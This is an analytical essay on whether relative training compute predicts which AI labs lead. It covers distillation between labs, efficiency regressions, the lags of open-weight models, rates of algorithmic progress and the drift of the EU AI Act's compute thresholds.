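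As an example of a student model surpassing its teacher, Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet, probably around version 3.5, was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He credits this largely to distillation from Opus inside Anthropic. However, Amodei wrote that no larger or more expensive model played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the example fails if Lambert is remembering the version correctly. Even if the example were correct, Anthropic also had its own compute and research to add to what Sonnet learned from Opus. A lab that follows others can surpass an older model it learned from in the same way, but the final gains would come from its own work.

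### When leaders hold back their best models

A lab can distill another lab's model only if it has access to it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a leading lab keeps a model to itself for six months, the follower has to learn from one that is at least six months older. If effective compute grows 4x a year, that older model is about 2x behind.

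Leading labs restricted some of their best models in 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil them. It offered Fable to the public, but with stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US lab's leading model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 also came out too late to have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

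A company can also sell access to a model while hiding its reasoning. Lambert says that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. No outsider has confirmed this. If the defences cut DeepSeek's July pace by the same proportion, between 120,000 and 1.2 million exchanges would still get through every two weeks. Even at the lower figure, it would take DeepSeek about three months to collect as many examples as it used to train the Qwen models. The exchanges might be less useful, though, if they no longer included the reasoning.

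If one company restricts distillation, distillers may switch to another company's models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* had already described an attempt to extract its models' reasoning that began in early July. Restrictions work much better if every leading lab adopts them, because a follower needs only one strong model to distil from.

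Restricting access to its models also costs the leader revenue that helps pay for its chips. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access soon, and thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while labs still sell it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a complete cut-off would be only a temporary setback. It would hurt independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot the most, since large technology companies have more data of their own.

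Withholding models also makes it harder to rank labs. If leading labs keep their strongest models private, a compute-constrained lab can match every publicly available model while its gap to the true frontier stays the same or grows.

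## How well relative compute ranks frontier models in practice

Some leading labs now withhold their best models, but it is still possible to test how well relative compute ranks the released ones. The largest study covers hundreds of models, most of them well below the frontier. Leading models have far fewer estimates of both compute and capability, but enough for a rough check.

### A regression on 809 models

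Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers owe their results to scale or to private methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, and calculated its training compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

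ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left side, called the log-odds, has no upper limit, even though the score can't exceed 100%. The term δ represents progress shared by all models of a period, ν the developer's own efficiency, and ε what remains for the individual model. Each effect converts into an efficiency multiplier, M = 10^(effect/β).

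The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The most efficient developers got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers did. Even after the regression accounted for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency among the ten major developers used its compute 41 times as well as one at the 10th.

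Mertens and colleagues used these estimates to explain how the frontier advanced. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. They attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to scale, which they summarise as 80–90%. These percentages depend on where the compute scale starts, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The second column below repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's lower figure for GPT-4.5's training compute.

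| Contribution to the change in log-odds | As published | With Epoch AI's compute for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Scale contributes the most in both columns. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead in frontier AI without better access to compute. Efficiency mattered more for weaker models. The compute major developers needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold.

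### Growth over time and ranking at one date

This comparison shows that the frontier advanced mainly because developers used more compute, but since GPT-4.5 came out 19 months after Llama 2 70B, it doesn't show that compute ranks labs correctly at any one date. The comparison could have looked the same if every lab's compute had grown at the same rate and their ranking by capability had been random.

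The regression compares models from the same period, but it gives each of the ten major developers its own efficiency term. For those developers, β therefore reflects how a company's large models compare with its own small ones. β could be high even if the developer with the most compute used it so inefficiently that its best model ranked last.

Across 809 models, compute explains about 32% of the variation in scores, and individual model effects account for 47%. Compute explains this much partly because the 95th percentile of compute is 1,321 times the 5th. Leading labs differ much less in compute, so it should explain less of the difference between their models' scores.

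The effect of compute also looks weaker among larger models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, β was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. At those values, ten times the compute would raise a score of 70% to about 87% in the smaller half and 79% in the larger half. Returns to compute may really be lower for large models, but errors in the compute figures would also lower β, and those figures are least reliable for large closed models.

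Sixteen of the models depend on third-party guesses about size and training data. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period, and still found scale to be the main driver. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using all 671 billion of its parameters. The usual estimate counts only the 37 billion parameters used for each token and gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times lower and only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. From Llama 2 70B to V3, scores rise by 1.8 in log-odds, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 1.5 of that to scale. With the lower compute figure and the same β, scale would account for only about 0.5, so this check gives their conclusion little support.

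Many of the 809 models in the sample are versions of the same pre-trained model, so there are far fewer than 809 independent training runs. The data also end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including o1. When Mertens and colleagues added those ten, scale explained less of the frontier's progress, though still more than any other factor.

### Whether DeepSeek was more efficient

Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, the lowest multiplier among the ten major developers. Their coefficients imply multipliers of about 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. If scarce compute made labs more efficient, we would expect DeepSeek's multiplier to be high.

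These figures are weak evidence that constrained labs are less efficient. The estimate for OpenAI is too imprecise to distinguish from DeepSeek's. Correcting V3's compute would raise that model's multiplier 18-fold. It would raise DeepSeek's average by less if the sample includes the lab's earlier dense models. OpenAI's multiplier might rise too, because the study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is about ten times Epoch AI's. The order of the labs also depends on which models are included. Among larger models, DeepSeek appears about seven times as efficient as Meta and six times as efficient as Alibaba, even with the high compute figure for V3.

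### How often the model with more compute should win

The spread in efficiency among individual models gives a rough idea of how reliably relative compute should rank them. Suppose two developers who are equally efficient on average release models at the same time, and each model's efficiency varies by chance, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found.

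| Compute ratio | Chance that the model with more compute scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 58% |
| 3 to 1 | 70% |
| 10 to 1 | 87% |
| 30 to 1 | 95% |

When two models were trained with nearly equal compute, which one ranks higher is close to a coin toss. With a tenfold advantage, the model with more compute ranks higher about 87% of the time. Accounting for the estimated differences between developers would lower that to about 82%. But labs take more care over their flagship models than over the average leaderboard entry, so flagships may vary less and compute may rank them better than the table suggests.

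### A rank correlation for 2025

Epoch AI scores most leading models on its Capabilities Index and estimates training compute for some of them. It has both figures for 2025 flagship models from eight developers, and the table below lists the highest-scoring one from each. Google is missing because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for the 2025 Gemini models.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | Rank by compute | Index score | Rank by score |
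|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August | 6.6×10²⁵ | 2 | 150.0 | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July | 5.0×10²⁶ | 1 | 147.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek, V3.2 | December | 4.2×10²⁴ | 6.5 | 146.5 | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | July | 4.8×10²⁴ | 4 | 145.8 | 4 |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 4.2×10²⁴ | 6.5 | 145.6 | 5 |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.7 | December | 4.4×10²⁴ | 5 | 144.6 | 6 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 3.3×10²⁵ | 3 | 142.0 | 7 |
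| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | April | 2.2×10²⁴ | 8 | 133.1 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here it is 0.60, but with only eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than one time in ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the biggest mismatch, partly because it is the oldest model in the table. Adjusting every model's compute for efficiency gains of 3x a year barely changes the correlation, to 0.57. Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. It scored 149.9 but has no compute estimate. It very probably used more compute than any of the Chinese models in the table, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about seven times as much as the largest of them. If so, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 would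 raise the correlation to nearly 0.8.

The eight models form 28 pairs, which show more clearly where compute predicts the winner:

| Compute ratio within the pair | Number of pairs | Model with more compute scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 12 | 12 |
| 6 to 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Below 3, excluding one tie in compute | 10 | 7 |

Four of the five pairs in the middle row compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Chinese models released five to ten months later, so the later release dates explain at least part of the result. The fifth compares Grok 4 with GPT-5. The perfect record in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because 11 of the 12 pairs include Grok 4 or GPT-5. Some of the wins are also very narrow. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and beat it by one point, and the uncertainty in either score is several times larger than that margin.

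The compute estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative". An earlier Epoch AI list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of the figure in the newer table. For some closed models on that list, researchers inferred training compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using such estimates would also make a test like this one partly circular, because a model with a high score would get a high compute estimate.

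### When more training compute gave a worse model

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute, yet it scored 12 points higher on the index. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods, which could cut the pre-training compute needed for a given result roughly tenfold. For example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the old ones.

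OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, and that competition from companies such as Anthropic made it unwilling to wait. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale up the new methods.

The two models came from the same lab at different dates, so comparing them doesn't test whether compute ranks labs correctly. Comparing GPT-4.5 with the version of DeepSeek-V3 released a month later is a better test. GPT-4.5 used about 115 times as much training compute but scored only half a point higher, 137.7 to 137.2. It had a clearer lead over the original V3 on MMLU-Pro, at 84.6% to 73.2%. If the labs had been equally efficient, that much more compute should have given GPT-4.5 an obvious lead on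 both measures.

xAI's models are the other important exception. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 beat it a month later with less than a seventh of the compute. Grok 3 did worse still. It scored 139.2 with 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, scored 142.0 with less than a tenth of that. This is a reversal across a tenfold gap, which doesn't show up in the pairs above because they include only one model per developer.

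Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, and that some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made. Those labs were spending heavily on experiments. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, explained that labs want to be sure their algorithms are right before committing to a large training run. If Grok fell short because it lacked those improvements, the size of one run is a poor measure of how much a lab's compute can improve its models.

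### Total lab compute as a predictor

Total compute explains the GPT-5 case better than training compute does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model got smaller. OpenAI could use the extra compute for experiments that made the smaller run more effective.

Data for comparing labs in this way are very limited. Epoch AI estimates the total compute that each of five US developers uses, regardless of who owns the chips. The table compares those estimates with each lab's best index score for a released model as of two dates.

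| Lab | Total compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Best score by December 2025 | Best score by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 154.2 | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 153.5 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 149.9 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 133.1 | 155.1 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 147.4 | 154.3 |

In December the two orders differ only in the last two places, giving a rank correlation of 0.9. By May they are identical, which would happen by chance one time in 120. The later comparison is probably fairer, because the chips a lab has in December help train the models it releases the following spring.

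This result is surprisingly good for labs whose compute differs by less than a factor of three, and luck probably played a part. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were less than half a point apart in May, and the uncertainty ranges of all five scores overlap. Most of the ranges for compute overlap too, with Google DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The scores also leave out models that labs did not release to the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and including them could have changed the order.

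xAI also looks less anomalous when developers are compared by total compute. Its largest training runs were bigger than its rivals', but it had the least compute of the five for everything else, and by May 2026 its best model ranked fifth. The size of its data centres is a misleading measure of the compute it uses, because its parent company, SpaceX, rents some of their capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use.

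Epoch AI has no comparable totals for Chinese labs, but judging by spending, Z.ai and MiniMax have far less compute than any of these US labs except perhaps the smallest. By May 2026, Z.ai's best score was 149.9, MiniMax's was 147.4, and that of Moonshot AI, another compute-constrained lab, was 151.6. All three were below SpaceXAI's 154.3, the lowest of the five US labs' best scores. Total compute therefore ranked the two groups correctly in spring 2026.

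Relative compute has not always ranked labs correctly. From the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 until Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta's best released model scored below DeepSeek's. At the end of 2025, Llama 4 Maverick was 11 to 13 points behind the best models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, although Meta by then had about a million H100-equivalents. Meta probably had far fewer chips when it trained Llama 4, but it was hardly compute-constrained. Pilz and colleagues had noted that a large budget doesn't guarantee a powerful model. This exception lasted about 15 months, long enough to matter to anyone using compute to predict which lab will lead.

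Total compute is also an imperfect predictor because much of it goes to serving users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Research and development compute might predict capability better, but nobody has published comparable figures for all the leading labs, so this is hard to test.

### How many months the followers trail

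Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago the frontier reached a follower's current level. Epoch AI tracks this for open-weight models, which are a rough stand-in for compute-constrained labs because the leading ones have recently come from Chinese developers. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has an index score of 151.6. Closed models had passed that level in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

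The newest results in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject. The other figures come from Epoch AI's estimates for its general index and from a test by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
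| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models on reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on the general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models on the general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |

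Much of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag and CAISI's estimate of eight months may come from how they measure it. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag becomes six months. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading labs don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The paper also notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which could inflate the gap on private tests.

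These figures provide little evidence that the lag grows with the compute gap. On the general index, the lag rose from three months to four, and the average score gap rose from about 7 points to 8. Over a similar period, the training compute gap between Chinese and US models also grew, though not dramatically, according to Epoch AI. Both changes are small, and the earlier lag is an average over almost three years. The lag of six or seven months found later in 2026 can't be used to extend the trend because it comes from different tests.

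The size of the lag is more informative than its trend. Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year and every lab's training compute grows 5x a year, about the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models since 2020. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by log 10 / log 15 years, or about 10 months, and a lab with a twentieth by about 13 months. If training compute grows more slowly, as it did for the best models after GPT-4, the expected lag is longer.

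The measured lags of four to eight months are shorter than a tenfold or twentyfold compute gap would predict. If effective compute grows 15x a year, they correspond to a gap of only about 2.5x to 6x. Constrained labs appear to make up a good part of their disadvantage, and distillation is one likely reason. Some of the difference may also arise because public benchmarks understate the lag. If they understate it by a factor of two, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become eight, much closer to the ten months that a tenfold gap predicts.

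## What happens to fixed mappings from compute to capability

Even if relative compute ranks the labs well, a fixed mapping from compute to capability goes out of date as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates of how fast it falls range from about 3x to 60x a year, partly because they measure different things.

### Estimates of the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

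L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

They then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with time, t, in years:

N_eff = N·exp(g_N·t) and D_eff = D·exp(g_D·t)

Better methods let a later model reach the same loss with fewer parameters (N) and fewer training tokens (D). Training compute is about 6·N·D, so if the required N and D fall at continuous annual rates g_N and g_D, the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(g_N + g_D) each year. The estimated factor is about 3, so g_N + g_D is about 1.1.

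This estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, calls that assumption "clearly false" and reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single score, S, and assumed that

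S = k·ln(C) + q

where C is training compute, k is how strongly the score rises with compute, and q is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in its Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of

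exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The frontier score itself rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the progress.

The 6x figure is very sensitive to k. A low k means that extra compute adds little to the score, so matching an improvement in methods would take a lot of compute, and the improvement looks large. Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of about 20x, while Llama 2 alone gives 0.20 and about 4x. The full range across the three families is 1x to 50x.

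The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. In the median line, the compute needed falls 16x a year. A weighted average of the lines gives 57x, which he rounds to 60x. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of roughly 40x a year.

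| Source | What falls | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a given benchmark score | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Lowest training compute that reaches a score others have already reached | 16x or 57x | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |
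| Epoch AI | All training compute for a given capability (a personal best guess) | 10x | 2x to 50x |

### Why the estimates differ

Scher estimated catch-up progress, or how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is how fast better methods would raise the best models' capability if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up is probably faster because a follower can distil the leader's model and already knows that the result is possible. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from their main estimate, while Scher included them because anyone trying to catch up will normally have stronger models to learn from.

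Catch-up also looks faster than it is when the first model to reach a score used more compute than necessary. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The fitted rate at that score is about 30,000x a year because xAI had used far more compute than it needed, not because the whole field became more efficient that week. When a critic raised this problem, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the median looks like the safer figure.

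The choice of tests also affects how much progress seems to come from better methods. Scher's index includes tasks such as using software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023, and newer developers may have tuned their models to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, an older study of image classifiers, describes a related problem. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

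Several estimates of efficiency gains fall near 3x or 4x a year, but their agreement is partly a coincidence because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is for training compute, another is Amodei's guess, which includes better hardware, and the third comes from the price of running models.

It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10x a year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI doubts that design differences could explain such a large factor and thinks better data, including text written by other models, explains much of it. Some of the rest may come from techniques that save a larger share of compute in larger runs. If data is the main cause, efficiency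 gains could spread more slowly than published designs do, because labs rarely release their training data.

### Three years of drift

If the compute needed for a capability starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is C₀/rᵗ. For a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, this gives:

| Rate per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
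| 3x | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1.1×10²⁴ | 3.7×10²³ |
| 6x | 1.7×10²⁴ | 2.8×10²³ | 4.6×10²² |
| 16x | 6.3×10²³ | 3.9×10²² | 2.4×10²¹ |
| 60x | 1.7×10²³ | 2.8×10²¹ | 4.6×10¹⁹ |

The bottom right figure is not a believable forecast, because it is about as much compute as the experiments behind the original Transformer took in 2017. Scher's data cover only two and a half years, and less than one year at most scores, so a rate of 60x may describe a burst of catching up that can't last for three years. The rows for 3x and 6x are more believable, but they still differ by a factor of eight.

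DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, some model would score 65 with around 1.9×10²³ FLOP, and gave an 80% interval from 1.9×10²² to 1.9×10²⁴. The critic predicted 3×10²³ FLOP. The old estimate of 3x a year would lead to 1.3×10²⁴, which is inside Scher's interval, so a result that supported that estimate wouldn't have clearly contradicted his forecast.

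### The EU's threshold

The European Union's AI Act contains a fixed mapping from compute to capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model is classified as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks. The threshold remains in the text consolidated on July 27, 2026, when a set of amendments came into force. Those amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of these models since August 2, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

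A capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the EU adopted the Act in 2024 would take about 1.1×10²⁴ two years later if efficiency improves 3x a year, or 2.8×10²³ at 6x. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose only if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or certain other media. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an earlier draft had suggested 10²². The compute needed for a capability that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, falls below 10²³ after 4.2 years at 3x, or 2.6 years at 6x. A new model with that capability might then not count as general-purpose at all.

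This drift is already visible among the 2025 flagship models ranked earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeds the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the later models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai scored higher than it did with less than half that amount of compute.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is closer to the EU threshold, with pre-training compute just 3% below it by the standard formula. The EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains, so the model's total is probably above the threshold.

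Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

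Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on its purpose. To catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, it has to fall at the rate of efficiency progress, perhaps 3x to 6x a year, but it has to rise with the largest training runs if it is meant to catch only the most advanced models of the day. The article's phrase "reflect the state of the art" could support either reading.

American rules have used a higher threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hampton treated that figure as a proxy for dangerous capability and thought Chinese developers might reach the equivalent within a few years through better algorithms, without advanced chips. A lab limited to 10²⁵ FLOP would need 25 months to do so if its algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year, or 15 months at 6x.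 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations, but applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Correcting for a drift

If efficiency improved at a steady, known rate, lawmakers could write a rule whose compute threshold falls over time. A threshold of 10²⁵/rᵗ FLOP, where r is the factor by which efficiency improves each year and t is the number of years since the threshold was set, would track the same capability indefinitely. The mapping from compute to capability would then only drift, as prices do with inflation.

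Nobody knows r well enough to do this for long. With Epoch AI's range of 2x to 50x, the threshold after three years could be anywhere from 1.3×10²⁴ to 8×10¹⁹ FLOP. Measuring again each year how much compute recent models needed to reach the chosen level would be safer. If regulators assumed 3x and the real rate were 6x, their threshold would be off by at most a factor of two, whereas without new measurements it would be off by a factor of eight after three years.

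A harder problem arises if the rate depends on the policy. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people adapt to the change. In the standard example, past data linked higher inflation with lower unemployment, but if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and the relationship would weaken or disappear. Estimates of r have the same weakness because they come mostly from years when leading labs could buy as many chips as they could afford. A government that uses r to decide how many chips a rival may have also changes what the rival's researchers work on.

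Suppose a government limits a rival to training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, to keep it from reaching a capability that currently takes 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves 3x a year, the limit works for 25 months. If scarcity pushes the rival's researchers to improve efficiency 5x a year, it works for only 17 months. If scarcity leaves them too few chips for experiments and they manage only 2x a year, it works for 40 months. The government can't tell from past data which of these will happen, because the data predate the limit.

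A legal compute threshold can also change developers' behaviour. A developer that wants to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP has a reason to prefer methods that don't add to the official count, even if they use more compute overall.

### Whether export controls sped up efficiency work

To show that the controls had this effect, researchers would need to estimate how fast Chinese labs would have improved without them. They could compare the change in Chinese labs' rate of progress with the change at similar labs elsewhere. Suppose both groups improved 2.5x a year before the controls, and afterward Chinese labs improved 5x a year and the others 3.5x. The Chinese rate doubled and the other rate rose by a factor of 1.4, so the controls might account for the remaining factor of about 1.4 (2 divided by 1.4). The case would be stronger if the labs that lost the most chips had improved the most.

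Real data would be messier. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so the export controls may also have sped up efficiency gains at the comparison labs, which would hide part of the effect. Distillation makes a follower look more efficient whether or not it is short of chips. Smuggling left some labs with more chips than the controls were meant to allow, and there are few labs to compare.

The usual evidence falls well short of such a test. DeepSeek-V3 was efficient and came after the controls, but that doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. Mertens and colleagues' low estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency doesn't settle the question either, because they compared developers with one another rather than comparing each developer before and after the controls.

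Scarcity of compute may also slow efficiency work. Hampton describes a Chinese lab that was developing techniques similar to those in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, at around the same time, but could apply them only to clips a few seconds long because it lacked compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would never have happened if compute had not become cheaper, because researchers short of compute run fewer experiments and spend their time on small tweaks of no lasting value. Hampton's example covers only one lab and the commenter offers no data, so it is still unclear whether scarcity speeds up or slows down efficiency work.

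### Compute outside pre-training

Labs now get much of a model's capability from work other than pre-training, which is another problem for the mapping and one that a better estimate of r wouldn't solve. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to an essay Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy staff. If better pre-training were the only change since then, regulators could update the threshold from time to time.

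Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the largest of these changes. OpenAI's o1, in its strongest setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o, which was probably o1's base model. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Official compute totals usually include this stage, but they count each operation the same as one in pre-training. In the simple model where a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, 10% more compute adds only 0.4 points. Part of o1's gain came from letting the model reason longer before it answered.

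Gains like this come suddenly, so a compute threshold that adjusts by date, based on earlier years' trends, would have missed most of the roughly tenfold compute saving from early reasoning models. Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with 4x to 5x a year for pre-training, so the split of total training compute between the two was changing fast.

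When a developer distils a large model into a small one, current rules typically count only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's compute. At that ratio, a student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take 3×10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Distillation preserves the broad abilities of today's largest models far less well, but the student could still be much stronger than its training compute suggests.

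The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the Biden order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Regulatory totals also exclude the compute used to train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

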